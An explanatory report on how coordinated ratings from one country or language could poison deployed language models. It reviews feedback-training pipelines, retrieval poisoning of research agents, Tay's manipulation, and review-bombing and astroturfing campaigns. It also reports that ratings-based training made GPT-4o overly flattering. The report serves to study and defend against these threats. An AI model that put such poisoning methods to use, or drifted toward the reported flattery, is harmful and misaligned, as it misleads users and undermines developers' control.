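# Poisoning of deployed AI models through user feedback from particular countries and languages

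## How does a deployed model learn from its users, and what is a regional feedback stream?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. Training continues after release. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers or type a correction, and the company may use those reactions to train the next version. The continuing flow of these reactions is the model's feedback stream, and the part that comes from one country or language community is a regional feedback stream.

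Almost any user can add to the stream, so people could poison it by deliberately putting misleading examples or ratings into the data a model will learn from. A few hundred people who dislike how a chatbot describes a border dispute would be a tiny fraction of its millions of users in English, but in a language with few users they might supply much of the feedback on that subject. Nationalist groups, political parties, companies promoting their products and people who just find it funny could all have reasons to try. No national or partisan campaign is publicly known to have changed a large language model through ratings. The concern is based on laboratory experiments and on what users have done to other kinds of systems.

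### What users send back

Some feedback is explicit, as when a user clicks thumbs up or down, puts a heart on a message, picks the better of two answers or reports a problem.

Most people never click a feedback button, so companies also watch what users do next. Copying an answer suggests it was useful, while asking for a retry or leaving suggests it wasn't. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore by continuing to type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company a very large record of accepted and rejected suggestions. A small experiment in the 2026 paper *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* also used mouse movements to improve predictions of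 which of two answers a person would prefer.

Users also correct chatbots in the chat itself. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, such as a rephrased request, a complaint, a correction or a demand for something missing. Praise was rare and not a very good guide. It tended to follow slightly more toxic prompts, apparently because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused.

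Corrections carry more information than praise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comments. On real conversations, all in English, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it was given the comments and 70% when it was not. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring on these conversations. A model that sorted the comments judged about 48% of them relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. It classed the rest as personal preferences, such as a user wanting the pasta recipe to be vegan.

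### From a thumbs-down to a new model

Suppose someone in Tallinn asks a chatbot in Estonian to summarise a political dispute, finds the answer slanted and clicks thumbs-down. Companies handle that click differently, but we can trace what happens to it fairly clearly from their own accounts.

The click attaches a label to a record of the conversation. Under Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models, the company receives the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating and comments, and details such as which model answered. In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company reserves the right to train on the entire conversation behind a thumb, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic keeps such conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using them, according to Anthropic's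 *Is my data used for model training?*

Next the company decides what to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety problems, then groups the remaining prompts by meaning and discards near-duplicates. A last step adjusts the mix, for instance so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. These steps protect privacy and keep the sample varied, but none is aimed at people who coordinate their ratings. Another team at Meta filtered less (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It left adversarial examples in its ratings data because a safety filter it tried had barely helped, and it relied on a separate safety score later in training.

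A lone thumbs-down records only that one person disliked one answer. To learn more from it, a company can pair the disliked answer with a better one. Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta's annotators rank alternative answers or rewrite bad ones. When a reviewer writes the replacement, the user has no say in it and has at most drawn attention to the original answer. The company can also keep the rating unpaired, as a positive or negative label on one answer. Either way, the result is preference data, a record of which answers people liked or preferred.

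One way to use preference data is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. It reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a number, and it is trained until the replies that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are expensive, so people rate a limited number of answers and the reward model scores the rest. The click in Tallinn can therefore affect the scores of answers that nobody in Estonia has seen.

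Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a reward model. It takes two answers to the same prompt and trains the chatbot to favour the preferred one over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen earlier copy of the chatbot does. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from single rated answers instead of pairs. A thumbs-up pushes the chatbot towards an answer and a thumbs-down pushes it away, so the Estonian click could be used in training unchanged. However, Liu and colleagues found that promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

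The updated model then has to pass tests before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated evaluations, hands-on checks by staff and safety tests, followed by a trial with a small number of users. In that trial the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings again, so ratings can count twice, once in training and once in the decision to release.

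### How much companies rely on ratings

The fullest public example comes from Han and colleagues. Users of the Meta AI assistant can press on a message to give it a heart, called a "Love reaction", and about 0.1% of messages received one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with Love reactions to 10% to provide enough of them to learn from. They combined this model's score with scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for Love reactions. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%.

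The heavier version also began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart at the close of a pleasant chat, and the model learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.72% for the version trained without hearts. This change to a deployed model came from ordinary clicks on one message in a thousand rather than an attack, and its developers had not asked for it.

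Nie and colleagues, on Meta's character team, were more cautious about raw user reactions, which they found noisy even after extensive filtering. They used trained annotators' judgements as their main reward. They kept two of the user signals they tried, the thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting, and used them only to select training examples. How much influence a hostile rater could have depends a good deal on which of these designs a company has chosen.

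OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in at least one release, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew that update within days because the model was too flattering. Google says that feedback helps it develop its machine-learning technologies, and Anthropic says that it may train on feedback, but neither company's policy describes the training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

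The time from rating to update ranges from hours to months. Cursor, which makes coding tools, needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours, after automated tests. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A shorter cycle leaves less time for anyone to review the ratings before they take effect.

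These accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the risk in a particular language. None of them gives the number of ratings per country or language, how much weight those ratings carry in a current general-purpose chatbot, or how many ratings a company will accept from one person before it becomes suspicious.

### Ratings, web text and retrieved pages

Web-text poisoning is a different kind of attack. Someone might publish hundreds of slanted pages, hoping that a company will collect them as training text for its next model. The attacker doesn't need an account with the chatbot or have to submit ratings.

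Retrieval poisoning targets the pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested it on AI systems that search the web and write reports, using an emulation instead of the live web. Adding as few as 13 words to one page's search snippet put the attacker's chosen product or business into 38–51% of the reports for which the search returned that snippet. The underlying model doesn't change, and if someone cleans up the page, later searches no longer return the planted text.

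Users who rate answers usually don't write any text for the model to repeat. They choose among answers the model has already produced, and those choices influence it through training, so the effect can persist after a rating campaign ends. Typed corrections are a borderline case because the user supplies text, but submits it through the product's own feedback. Success at planting web pages is therefore weak evidence about what a rating campaign could do.

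### How a stream becomes regional

A rating belongs to a regional stream based on what the company records with it: the language of the menus, the language of the prompt, the country of the account, or the local version of the product. These markers often don't match. For example, an Estonian student in Helsinki may use English menus, type in Estonian and connect from Finland.

Companies keep and use such markers. For up to three years, Google stores chats that its reviewers have read, along with related data such as language and location. Nie and colleagues used region and language to select conversations for training, matching the mix to either real traffic or targets set in advance. If a target gives a small language more than its share of traffic, a conversation in that language is more likely to enter the training data than one in English, which helps the language's speakers but would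 also help an attacker.

Privacy law and company policy also restrict which countries' feedback is used for training. Microsoft said in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would not train its Copilot assistant on consumer data from the European Economic Area until further notice. Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* reproduced a longer list of excluded countries, which included Spain but not Mexico. Under those terms, Copilot could still be trained on Spanish-language feedback from users in Mexico, but not from users in Spain.

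Local versions of a model may separate feedback by country even further. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia and exploring similar work with other countries (*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, 2026). Its rules allow localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. The announcement covers local curricula and teaching methods but does not mention ratings, so it is only a possibility that Estonian feedback would form a separate stream and train a separate model.

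Local partners can also collect preferences themselves. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors, without needing an account, put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The government publishes the votes, and some developers already train models on the data, although the licence restricts training on answers from proprietary models. Since November 2025 the team has been adapting the site to other languages, with Danish data due first.

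### Why small languages have fewer ratings and weaker checks

French is a major world language, and compar:IA is among its largest open collections of this kind. Even so, the July 2026 release that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed contained only 137,293 votes after ties and other languages were excluded. Danish accounted for 1,240 of the site's prompts by February 2026, or 0.31%. Termignon and colleagues aim to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language, which would be a large increase but still a small dataset.

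Companies probably hold far more than this, since their products have far more users, but the same arithmetic applies. If an assistant sent a million messages a month in one language, Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages would yield about a thousand hearts a month across all topics, and only a handful of those might concern any one political dispute.

The checks on a new model are also weaker in these languages. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, because that is faster and cheaper than paying people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned the technique, but only 33 that applied it in multilingual or low-resource settings (low-resource languages have little text and few tools to train on). Those papers often relied on a single judge model, and the survey warns that automatic judges tend to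 overestimate quality in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers must validate the judge separately for each language before deploying it.

Automatic judges are unreliable in English too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave one pairs of answers in which only one answer fixed a problem that a real user had complained about, and the judge chose that answer in 34–54% of cases. To find out whether its chatbot's answers had drifted in Estonian or Danish, a company would need people who read the language to review them, and expert annotators are scarce in many smaller languages.

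## Have users already corrupted systems that learn from them?

Users have changed what earlier chatbots said, and they may have done the same to two translation services. The evidence is strongest for SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that Thai users taught to swear and to insult politicians in 2012. It is also strong for Microsoft's Tay, which trolls got to post racist messages in 2016, although much of what Tay posted was repetition rather than learning. The evidence for Bing Translator is one Microsoft executive's opinion that users probably caused an insulting translation, and for Google Translate there is only suspicion.

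In all four cases, users could supply text, as new replies, messages or suggested translations. None of these systems was a large language model learning from thumbs up and thumbs down. The cases are therefore better evidence that people will abuse a feedback channel than of what ratings alone can do.

### SimSimi in Thailand

SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, gives replies written by its users. When someone types a sentence, the program searches a database of stored responses and returns one at random, according to The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016). IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* explains that users can attach a reply to a keyword, such as a person's name, and the app may then show that reply to anyone who types the name. Neither article mentions a minimum number of users who must agree on a reply before the app shows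 it.

The app became a hit in Thailand within a few weeks in early 2012. According to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*, it often produced offensive remarks when people typed certain names, particularly politicians' names. The information minister threatened to prosecute users who posted libellous remarks, even if the app had generated them. The culture ministry was more worried about swearing, and the government asked the developer to help remove rude replies. Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) mocked the officials' outrage but also reported that the developer had agreed. According to PRI, the developer would accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them, so it was apparently relying on people in Thailand to identify rude Thai words.

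None of these reports identifies an organised group, and thousands of people separately typing in rude jokes would have had the same result. The case is strong because the cause is hardly in doubt. SimSimi's developer advertises that people have manually taught it every word of its responses.

In November 2016, after the clean-up, The Next Web still found most of SimSimi's replies extremely rude or even racist. In late March 2017 the company suspended the app in Ireland after parents and schools complained about abuse aimed at named children. The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users* reported that Irish users who opened the app saw the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". The company later suspended it in Brazil too.

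SimSimi had some protections. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, described a tool that let people enter their own name to stop others from teaching the bot replies about it, but this only helped people who knew about the tool. Users can get past word filters by deliberately misspelling words, according to *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, in which Song, Hong and colleagues analysed more than 6.2 million pairs of messages from SimSimi's logs.

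### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a teenage girl, on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. People could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. Its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material written by comedians, and they planned for it to learn more language from its conversations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

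A few hours after the launch, someone on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon praised Hitler and wished death on feminists. It posted more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline the day after the launch.

Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever the user typed next. A search of Tay's tweets, described in a 2016 article preserved in the AI Incident Database, showed that many of the nastiest were repeated this way. CNN reported that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. That doesn't require lasting learning either, since a chatbot can respond to what someone has just said without carrying it into conversations with others.

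The usual evidence that Tay did learn from the trolls is its reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay absorbed from the attack. The user hadn't asked Tay to say this, but the article doesn't cite any earlier message that taught Tay the idea. Tay could also have built the sentence from the public data it started with.

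The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first claimed that Tay had reused text planted by trolls, then withdrew the claim for lack of evidence and concluded that Tay had only repeated text on request. A later update cited a press report that repetition explained only some of the offensive comments. We know that a coordinated group got a major company's chatbot to publish abuse within a day, but not how far their messages changed its answers to other users.

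Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). It blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a specific vulnerability, and admitted that it had overlooked this kind of abuse. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft didn't say what the vulnerability was. CNN observed that Microsoft had filtered the data it used to build Tay but apparently not what Tay learned afterwards.

Tay's successor, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019 and shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. That limited the damage a user could do, but it also meant Zo wouldn't discuss much of the news. An attack like the one on Tay wasn't inevitable, since Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce worked similarly and CNN reported that 40 million people in China were using it without trouble.

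### Bing Translator and "Daesh"

In August 2016, people in Saudi Arabia noticed that Microsoft's Bing Translator was turning "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for Islamic State, into "Saudi Arabia". Many called for a boycott. A spokesperson told The Independent that Microsoft fixed the translation within hours of learning about it (*Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*).

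Mamdouh Najjar, a vice president at Microsoft and its national technology officer in Saudi Arabia, apologised and told Huffington Post Arabi that users' suggestions could have produced the error. Bing let users suggest translations, and it automatically made a suggestion the preferred answer if enough people, usually more than 1,000, submitted it.

News reports differed in how firmly they blamed crowdsourcing for Bing's translation of "Daesh" as "Saudi Arabia". The Independent presented it as the cause. Digital Journal's *Microsoft apologises as Bing translates ‘Daesh’ to ‘Saudi Arabia’* reported that people had apparently flooded Bing with the suggestion, but that the cause remained uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* quoted a later tweet in which Najjar said there were many possible reasons and Microsoft was still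 looking for the right one. Microsoft never confirmed the cause, and nobody has identified the people who supposedly made the suggestions.

If Najjar was right, the attackers would only have needed to persuade about a thousand people to submit the same two words, without understanding the translation software. It isn't clear from Najjar's explanation whether one person with many accounts could have reached Bing's threshold.

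Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)* describes a more cautious system for collecting corrections on websites that used its translation software. Readers could propose better translations and vote on other people's proposals, but each site's administrators decided whether to adopt them. There is no evidence that the "Daesh" suggestions came through this system, and its approval step doesn't fit Najjar's description of automatic promotion.

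The translation could also have gone wrong without any campaign. Earlier that year, Google Translate had rendered the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" as "Mordor", the evil land in *The Lord of the Rings*. Google said its software translates by looking for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents and sometimes makes mistakes. Bing might have learned its association in the same way if enough web pages used "Daesh" as an insult for Saudi Arabia.

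Microsoft said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat but didn't describe them. It closed the Collaborative Translation Framework on 31 January 2018, but apparently not because of the "Daesh" case. Microsoft (2017) said the replacement was faster and gave customers more control over their data, while *Microsoft MT*, a notice for software developers, attributed the change to an EU privacy regulation.

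### Google Translate and China

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong against a proposed extradition law, Google Translate rendered "sad" as "happy" when translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" from English into Chinese. An AFP reporter reproduced the error, and an hour later the translation was correct, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019).

Google said its software relies on patterns in millions of existing translations and sometimes turns a negative into a positive. Al Arabiya's *Hong Kongers alarmed by Google translation gaffe* (2019) reported that Danny Sullivan, a Google official, said the company was looking into why the mistranslation had happened.

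People suspected sabotage partly because Google invited users to change its translations. According to Search Engine Journal, anyone could click a pencil icon and submit a better version, and volunteers in a separate programme wrote translations and rated existing ones. The linguistics blog Language Log reported the error in *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), and two commenters pointed out that people could submit false corrections. US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive that Beijing would target the company's products for manipulation, but he gave no evidence that this had happened here (Hawley's office, *Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation “Mistake”*, 2019).

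The linguist Mark Liberman offered a more mundane explanation in the blog's comments. Translation software favours word sequences that are common in the target language. If Chinese texts about Hong Kong joining China are mostly happy ones, the software may produce "happy" even when the English says "sad". AFP's reporter got the same error with some other pairs of countries and territories, which also suggests a general fault in the software.

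A similar error in January 2021 gives more support to Liberman's view. Google Translate was rendering "China breaks promise" as "China keeps its promise", and Language Log's *Google Translate Sabotage, part 2* (2021) again suggested that someone had tampered with the system. One reader tested five versions of the sentence and got the wrong meaning in three for China, but also in two for America. Another got "keeps" when the subject was Taiwan's president or a panda. People trying to flatter Beijing would have had little reason to do the same for America or Taiwan's president.

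The mistranslations of November 2021 are harder to explain in this way. Chinese users found that Google Translate turned "AIDS" into "Communist Party of China Central Committee" and "AIDS patient" into "Wuhan resident". A forum post by sunnylin01, *Google's inappropriate translation sparks online outrage in China* (2021), reposted the details from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Google again blamed patterns in existing translations and fixed the problem the same evening. OECD's *Google Translate AI Produces Offensive Anti-Chinese Translations* (2021), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also attributes the mistranslations to machine error, but it is a machine-written summary, not an independent investigation.

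A translation that replaces a disease with the name of a political party looks more like a deliberate insult than one that drops a "not". But the insult could have come from web pages as easily as from suggested edits, and Google hasn't published the edits it received for those words. It's also unclear how much influence the edits had. A volunteer adviser on Google's help forum, replying to *I translate Chinese to English* (Yip, 2020), wrote that enough matching reports generally led a linguist to check the translation. If that was the normal process, saboteurs would also have needed to get past a human reviewer.

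In March 2024, Google turned off Google Translate's Contribute feature, which let users suggest translations. Google (2024) said the reason was improvements in its own systems and didn't mention abuse. The decision was a loss for smaller languages. Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* quoted a volunteer for Fulfulde, a West African language, who feared that the community's 52,600 contributions had been wasted.

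Alarming translations continued after the feature closed, including a set from April 2025 recorded in OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations* (2025). This is some evidence that the software can go wrong without such edits, but user feedback could still have contributed, because Google still invites users to rate translations and submit improved versions (*Submit Translate feedback*).

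### Has anyone done this to a large language model?

No campaign of any kind is publicly known to have changed a large language model through ratings, though some user complaints could be mistaken for evidence of one. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) studied reviews of a companion chatbot that had made unwanted sexual advances. One reviewer thought that other users had corrupted the bot by talking to it badly, but this was a guess, made without access to the training data. Other reviewers blamed the company, which they thought was using the advances to sell premium subscriptions.

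Ordinary ratings can push a deployed model toward behavior its developers didn't want, as happened with the goodbyes from Meta's assistant and probably with the flattery from GPT-4o. Neither case shows that a small group could choose the behavior.

The lack of known attacks is evidence that crude attacks have not often succeeded. The people who attacked Tay wanted an audience and shared screenshots of the results. If a similar group had made a popular chatbot repeat a slogan to everyone, we would probably have heard about it.

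A subtler campaign would be much harder to notice. SimSimi's insults and Bing's "Saudi Arabia" were obviously wrong, and many people could see the same words. A ratings campaign might only make a chatbot slightly more sympathetic to one side of a border dispute. Chatbots also vary their answers, so two users who compared screenshots might find differences that had nothing to do with ratings. Fewer people would be checking the answers in a language with few speakers.

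Even if someone noticed a change, they would have trouble finding the cause. Outsiders can't see which conversations a company trained on, who rated them or how much those ratings counted. The same slant could come from web text, paid annotators or a deliberate decision by the company. In the Google Translate cases, people knew exactly which words were mistranslated and could test variations within minutes, but they still couldn't find out whether anyone had submitted false corrections.

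The company could investigate only if it had kept the right records and thought to look. It might also keep the result private, since publishing the details could embarrass it and help the next attacker. Microsoft withheld the details of both Tay's vulnerability and its new protections for Bing. Public datasets such as the French government's compar:IA are easier to check because outsiders can search the votes for suspicious patterns, but most ratings that companies train on are not public.

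## Who organises rating campaigns within one country or language?

Film databases, game shops and social networks have dealt with organised rating campaigns for years, often in public view. The organisers include nationalists on Turkish message boards, businesses that sell fake popularity, and a Vietnamese group apparently run by people paid by the military.

Many of these campaigns are brigading, in which many people coordinate to swing votes, ratings or reports. Others use Sybil accounts, which one person or group runs while pretending that they belong to independent users. None of the campaigns described here trained a language model, so they show who is willing to organise and how many accounts organisers can gather, but not what the same effort would do to a chatbot.

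### One-star votes against *The Promise*

*The Promise* is a love story set during the Armenian genocide, in which an estimated 1.5 million Armenians died in the last years of the Ottoman Empire. Turkey's government denies that it was a genocide. The film premiered at the Toronto film festival in September 2016 but didn't open in American cinemas until April 2017. In the meantime, people could rate it on IMDb, a film database whose users give scores from one to ten stars.

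The Independent reported that by October 2016 the film had 86,704 ratings, although it had apparently had only three public screenings. The ratings included 55,126 one-star votes and 30,639 ten-star votes, with only 939 in between. Most of the voters were men outside the United States. Mike Medavoy, a producer of the film, said in The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *The Promise* (2016) that 70,000 people had voted against it the day after its first screening. That looks like an exaggeration, since the film had fewer one-star votes than that several weeks later, but cinema audiences can't have cast most of the one-star votes.

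Users of a Turkish message board decided to flood *The Promise* with one-star ratings before its release, according to the South China Morning Post's *Web users try to sink Christian Bale’s new movie*. One user warned that the trailer already had 700,000 views and that they needed to act urgently. The Raoul Wallenberg Foundation's *Historic romance The Promise is targeted by Turkish online trolls* identified one source of the campaign as Incisozluk, a forum where people often organised trolling. At one point the film's score fell to 1.8, close to the lowest on the rating site.

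Armenians organised too. An organiser at a Toronto university asked members of the Armenian students' association to raise the film's score, and told The Ryersonian that the entire community was working to get the votes up. Around the time of the film's release, The Playlist found about 61,700 one-star votes and 65,600 ten-star votes. One-star votes had risen by about 6,600 since October, while ten-star votes had more than doubled. A simple average of all the ratings would have risen from 4.2 to 5.6.

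The hostile campaign therefore had most of its effect within weeks, and its opponents took months to catch up. They knew to respond because IMDb displays the score and the number of votes. Chatbot companies don't publish running totals of thumbs-down ratings on a disputed subject, so opponents of a campaign there might never learn about it.

It's unclear how many people took part. Terry George, the film's director, suspected that bots had cast many of the one-star votes, but outsiders couldn't check. The Independent reported that IMDb's policy was not to interfere with users' ratings. Follows notes in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score* that the site now shows vote counts for the five countries that vote most on each film, which would make a national campaign easier to spot.

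Other films about the same history have also had extreme ratings. Significance's *The Promise on IMDb* describes a search for highly polarised films that found 34 after filtering by genre and number of votes. Five were about the Armenian genocide and two about the history of the Ottoman Empire. This suggests that *The Promise* wasn't an isolated case, but it doesn't prove there was a campaign against each film, because genuine viewers may also disagree sharply about them.

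### Review bombing on Steam

Steam, a large online shop for PC games, asks players whether they recommend a game and shows the percentage who do. This system is more like a chatbot's thumbs up and thumbs down than IMDb's ten-star scale is. Players sometimes "review bomb" a game by posting many negative reviews in a short time, and they may all speak the same language. In February 2019, Chinese players did this to *Devotion*, a Taiwanese horror game, after finding an insult to China's leader, Xi Jinping, hidden in its artwork.

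Valve, the company that runs Steam, announced a filter for off-topic reviews the following month. Software looks for unusual bursts of reviews and alerts Valve's staff, who investigate whether the complaint relates to the game. If it doesn't, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the score. The reviews stay on the page, and players can change a setting to count them again.

With this approach, Valve doesn't have to judge whether each reviewer was sincere, but honest reviews from the same days don't count either. A group that spread its reviews over several months might also not cause a burst large enough for the software to detect.

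Valve made a different change in August 2025, when it introduced separate review scores for different languages. The scores are on by default, but users can switch them off, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025). Players now see a score based only on reviews in their own language, if there are enough. heise online's *Steam differentiates between user reviews by language* reports Valve's reason, which was that players in different regions can experience the same game very differently. For example, a bad Polish translation affects only people who play in Polish.

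At launch, Valve calculated a separate score for a language only if a game had more than 2,000 reviews in total and at least 200 in that language. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, including 300 in Czech, and 90% are positive both overall and in Czech. A group then posts 200 negative reviews in Czech. A single worldwide score would fall from 90% to 88%, which few people would notice. With separate scores, the score shown to Czech players falls from 90% to 54%, while the English and Chinese scores stay the same.

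Separate scores for each language thus protect the rest of the world from a campaign by Czech nationalists, for example, but make it much easier for them to influence other Czechs. PC Gamer's *Steam launches language specific review scores* cautioned that the scores might also encourage geopolitical rivalries, as players in one region object to the opinions of players in another.

A chatbot company would face the same trade-off if it trained on each language's ratings separately. It might also have less protection than Valve, because a Steam reviewer needs to have the game on their account. For a paid game, 200 fake reviewers would usually need 200 copies, whereas accounts on many chatbots are free.

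### Fake trends for sale in Turkey

People with money can hire someone who already controls thousands of accounts instead of recruiting supporters. Twitter (now X) shows users a list of trends, which are words and hashtags that have suddenly become popular. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) examines how attackers put phrases on the Turkish list. "Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support, and these attacks were ephemeral because the attackers quickly deleted the evidence.

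An attacker creates a trend by having hundreds of accounts post the chosen phrase at almost the same time. Software adds a few random Turkish dictionary words to each tweet, producing nonsense such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which is apparently varied enough to get past the spam filters. The accounts then delete the tweets, usually within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed its trends list every five minutes but didn't check whether the tweets behind a trend still existed, so the phrase stayed up. Anyone who clicked on it saw only what the customer and other users had posted since.

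The researchers confirmed this by giving the attackers access to a Twitter account. Some fake trends advertised a scheme that promised users free followers in return for their login details, so the researchers created an account and signed it up. Over the next six months, the attackers used it to post and delete 563 tweets.

Elmas and colleagues found 108,682 accounts that had helped promote 19,485 different phrases between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of the top five trends in Turkey each day. The researchers estimated that about 95% of attacks succeeded, although their method was less likely to detect weak attempts.

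Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of 1,031 accounts the researchers examined, 486 had recent posts that seemed to come from a human, and the researchers suspected that attackers had taken over most or all of these. Some owners regularly posted opposition slogans, while the deleted tweets from their accounts expressed love for President Erdoğan. The researchers contacted 13 owners, who either hadn't known their accounts had been taken over or didn't think it was serious enough to deal with.

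The attackers also faked the accounts' locations, probably to make support look nationwide. The researchers found that accounts that had posted from at least two places appeared to travel an average of 24,582 km in about a week. A chatbot company that sorted ratings by reported location could therefore count a rented account in whichever country its operator had chosen.

The customers' motives varied. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019, 2,131 were advertisements, mostly for betting websites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, many from people who wanted jobs in particular professions, and 802 were political. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, so the group's operator was probably selling to both sides.

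Paid activity can also set off a genuine reaction. In September 2018, attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Turkish Twitter's trending list, and many real users then joined the argument. According to Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, at least five academic studies treated the hashtag as the work of ordinary users, by which time the tweets that had started it were gone.

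Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the attacks in 2019 and 2020, but the attacks continued. Twitter repeatedly removed or disabled accounts in large batches, and the attackers replaced them. A purge in late 2021 stopped more than 10,000 accounts. The average share of fake trends in the top five then fell to 10% by March 2022, but rose back to 20% by November. By that time Elmas had identified more than 212,000 accounts.

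The attackers seem to keep accounts in reserve. Of the accounts that Twitter hadn't suspended, 65% first took part in an attack more than a year after they were created. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a much larger stockpile of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. It found them while investigating fraud and doesn't connect them with ratings or AI.

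### False reports on Facebook

Reporting a post for breaking the rules is another form of user feedback, and platforms may respond by removing the post or suspending its author. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began developing policies against organised abuse of this kind in 2021. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, defined mass reporting as people working together to report an account or post so that Meta wrongly takes it down. Meta uses "brigading" to mean people working together to post large numbers of comments or messages to harass or silence someone. Others use the word more broadly, and Media Manipulation Casebook's *Vote brigading*, for example, applies it to coordinated votes and reviews.

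In December 2021 Meta announced it had removed a mass-reporting network in Vietnam. Its members had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government, sometimes submitting thousands of complaints against their targets. They mostly used their real accounts and duplicates of them. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* says some also made fake accounts that posed as a target, then reported the target's real account as the fake. The activist Nguyen Van Dai said attackers had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time.

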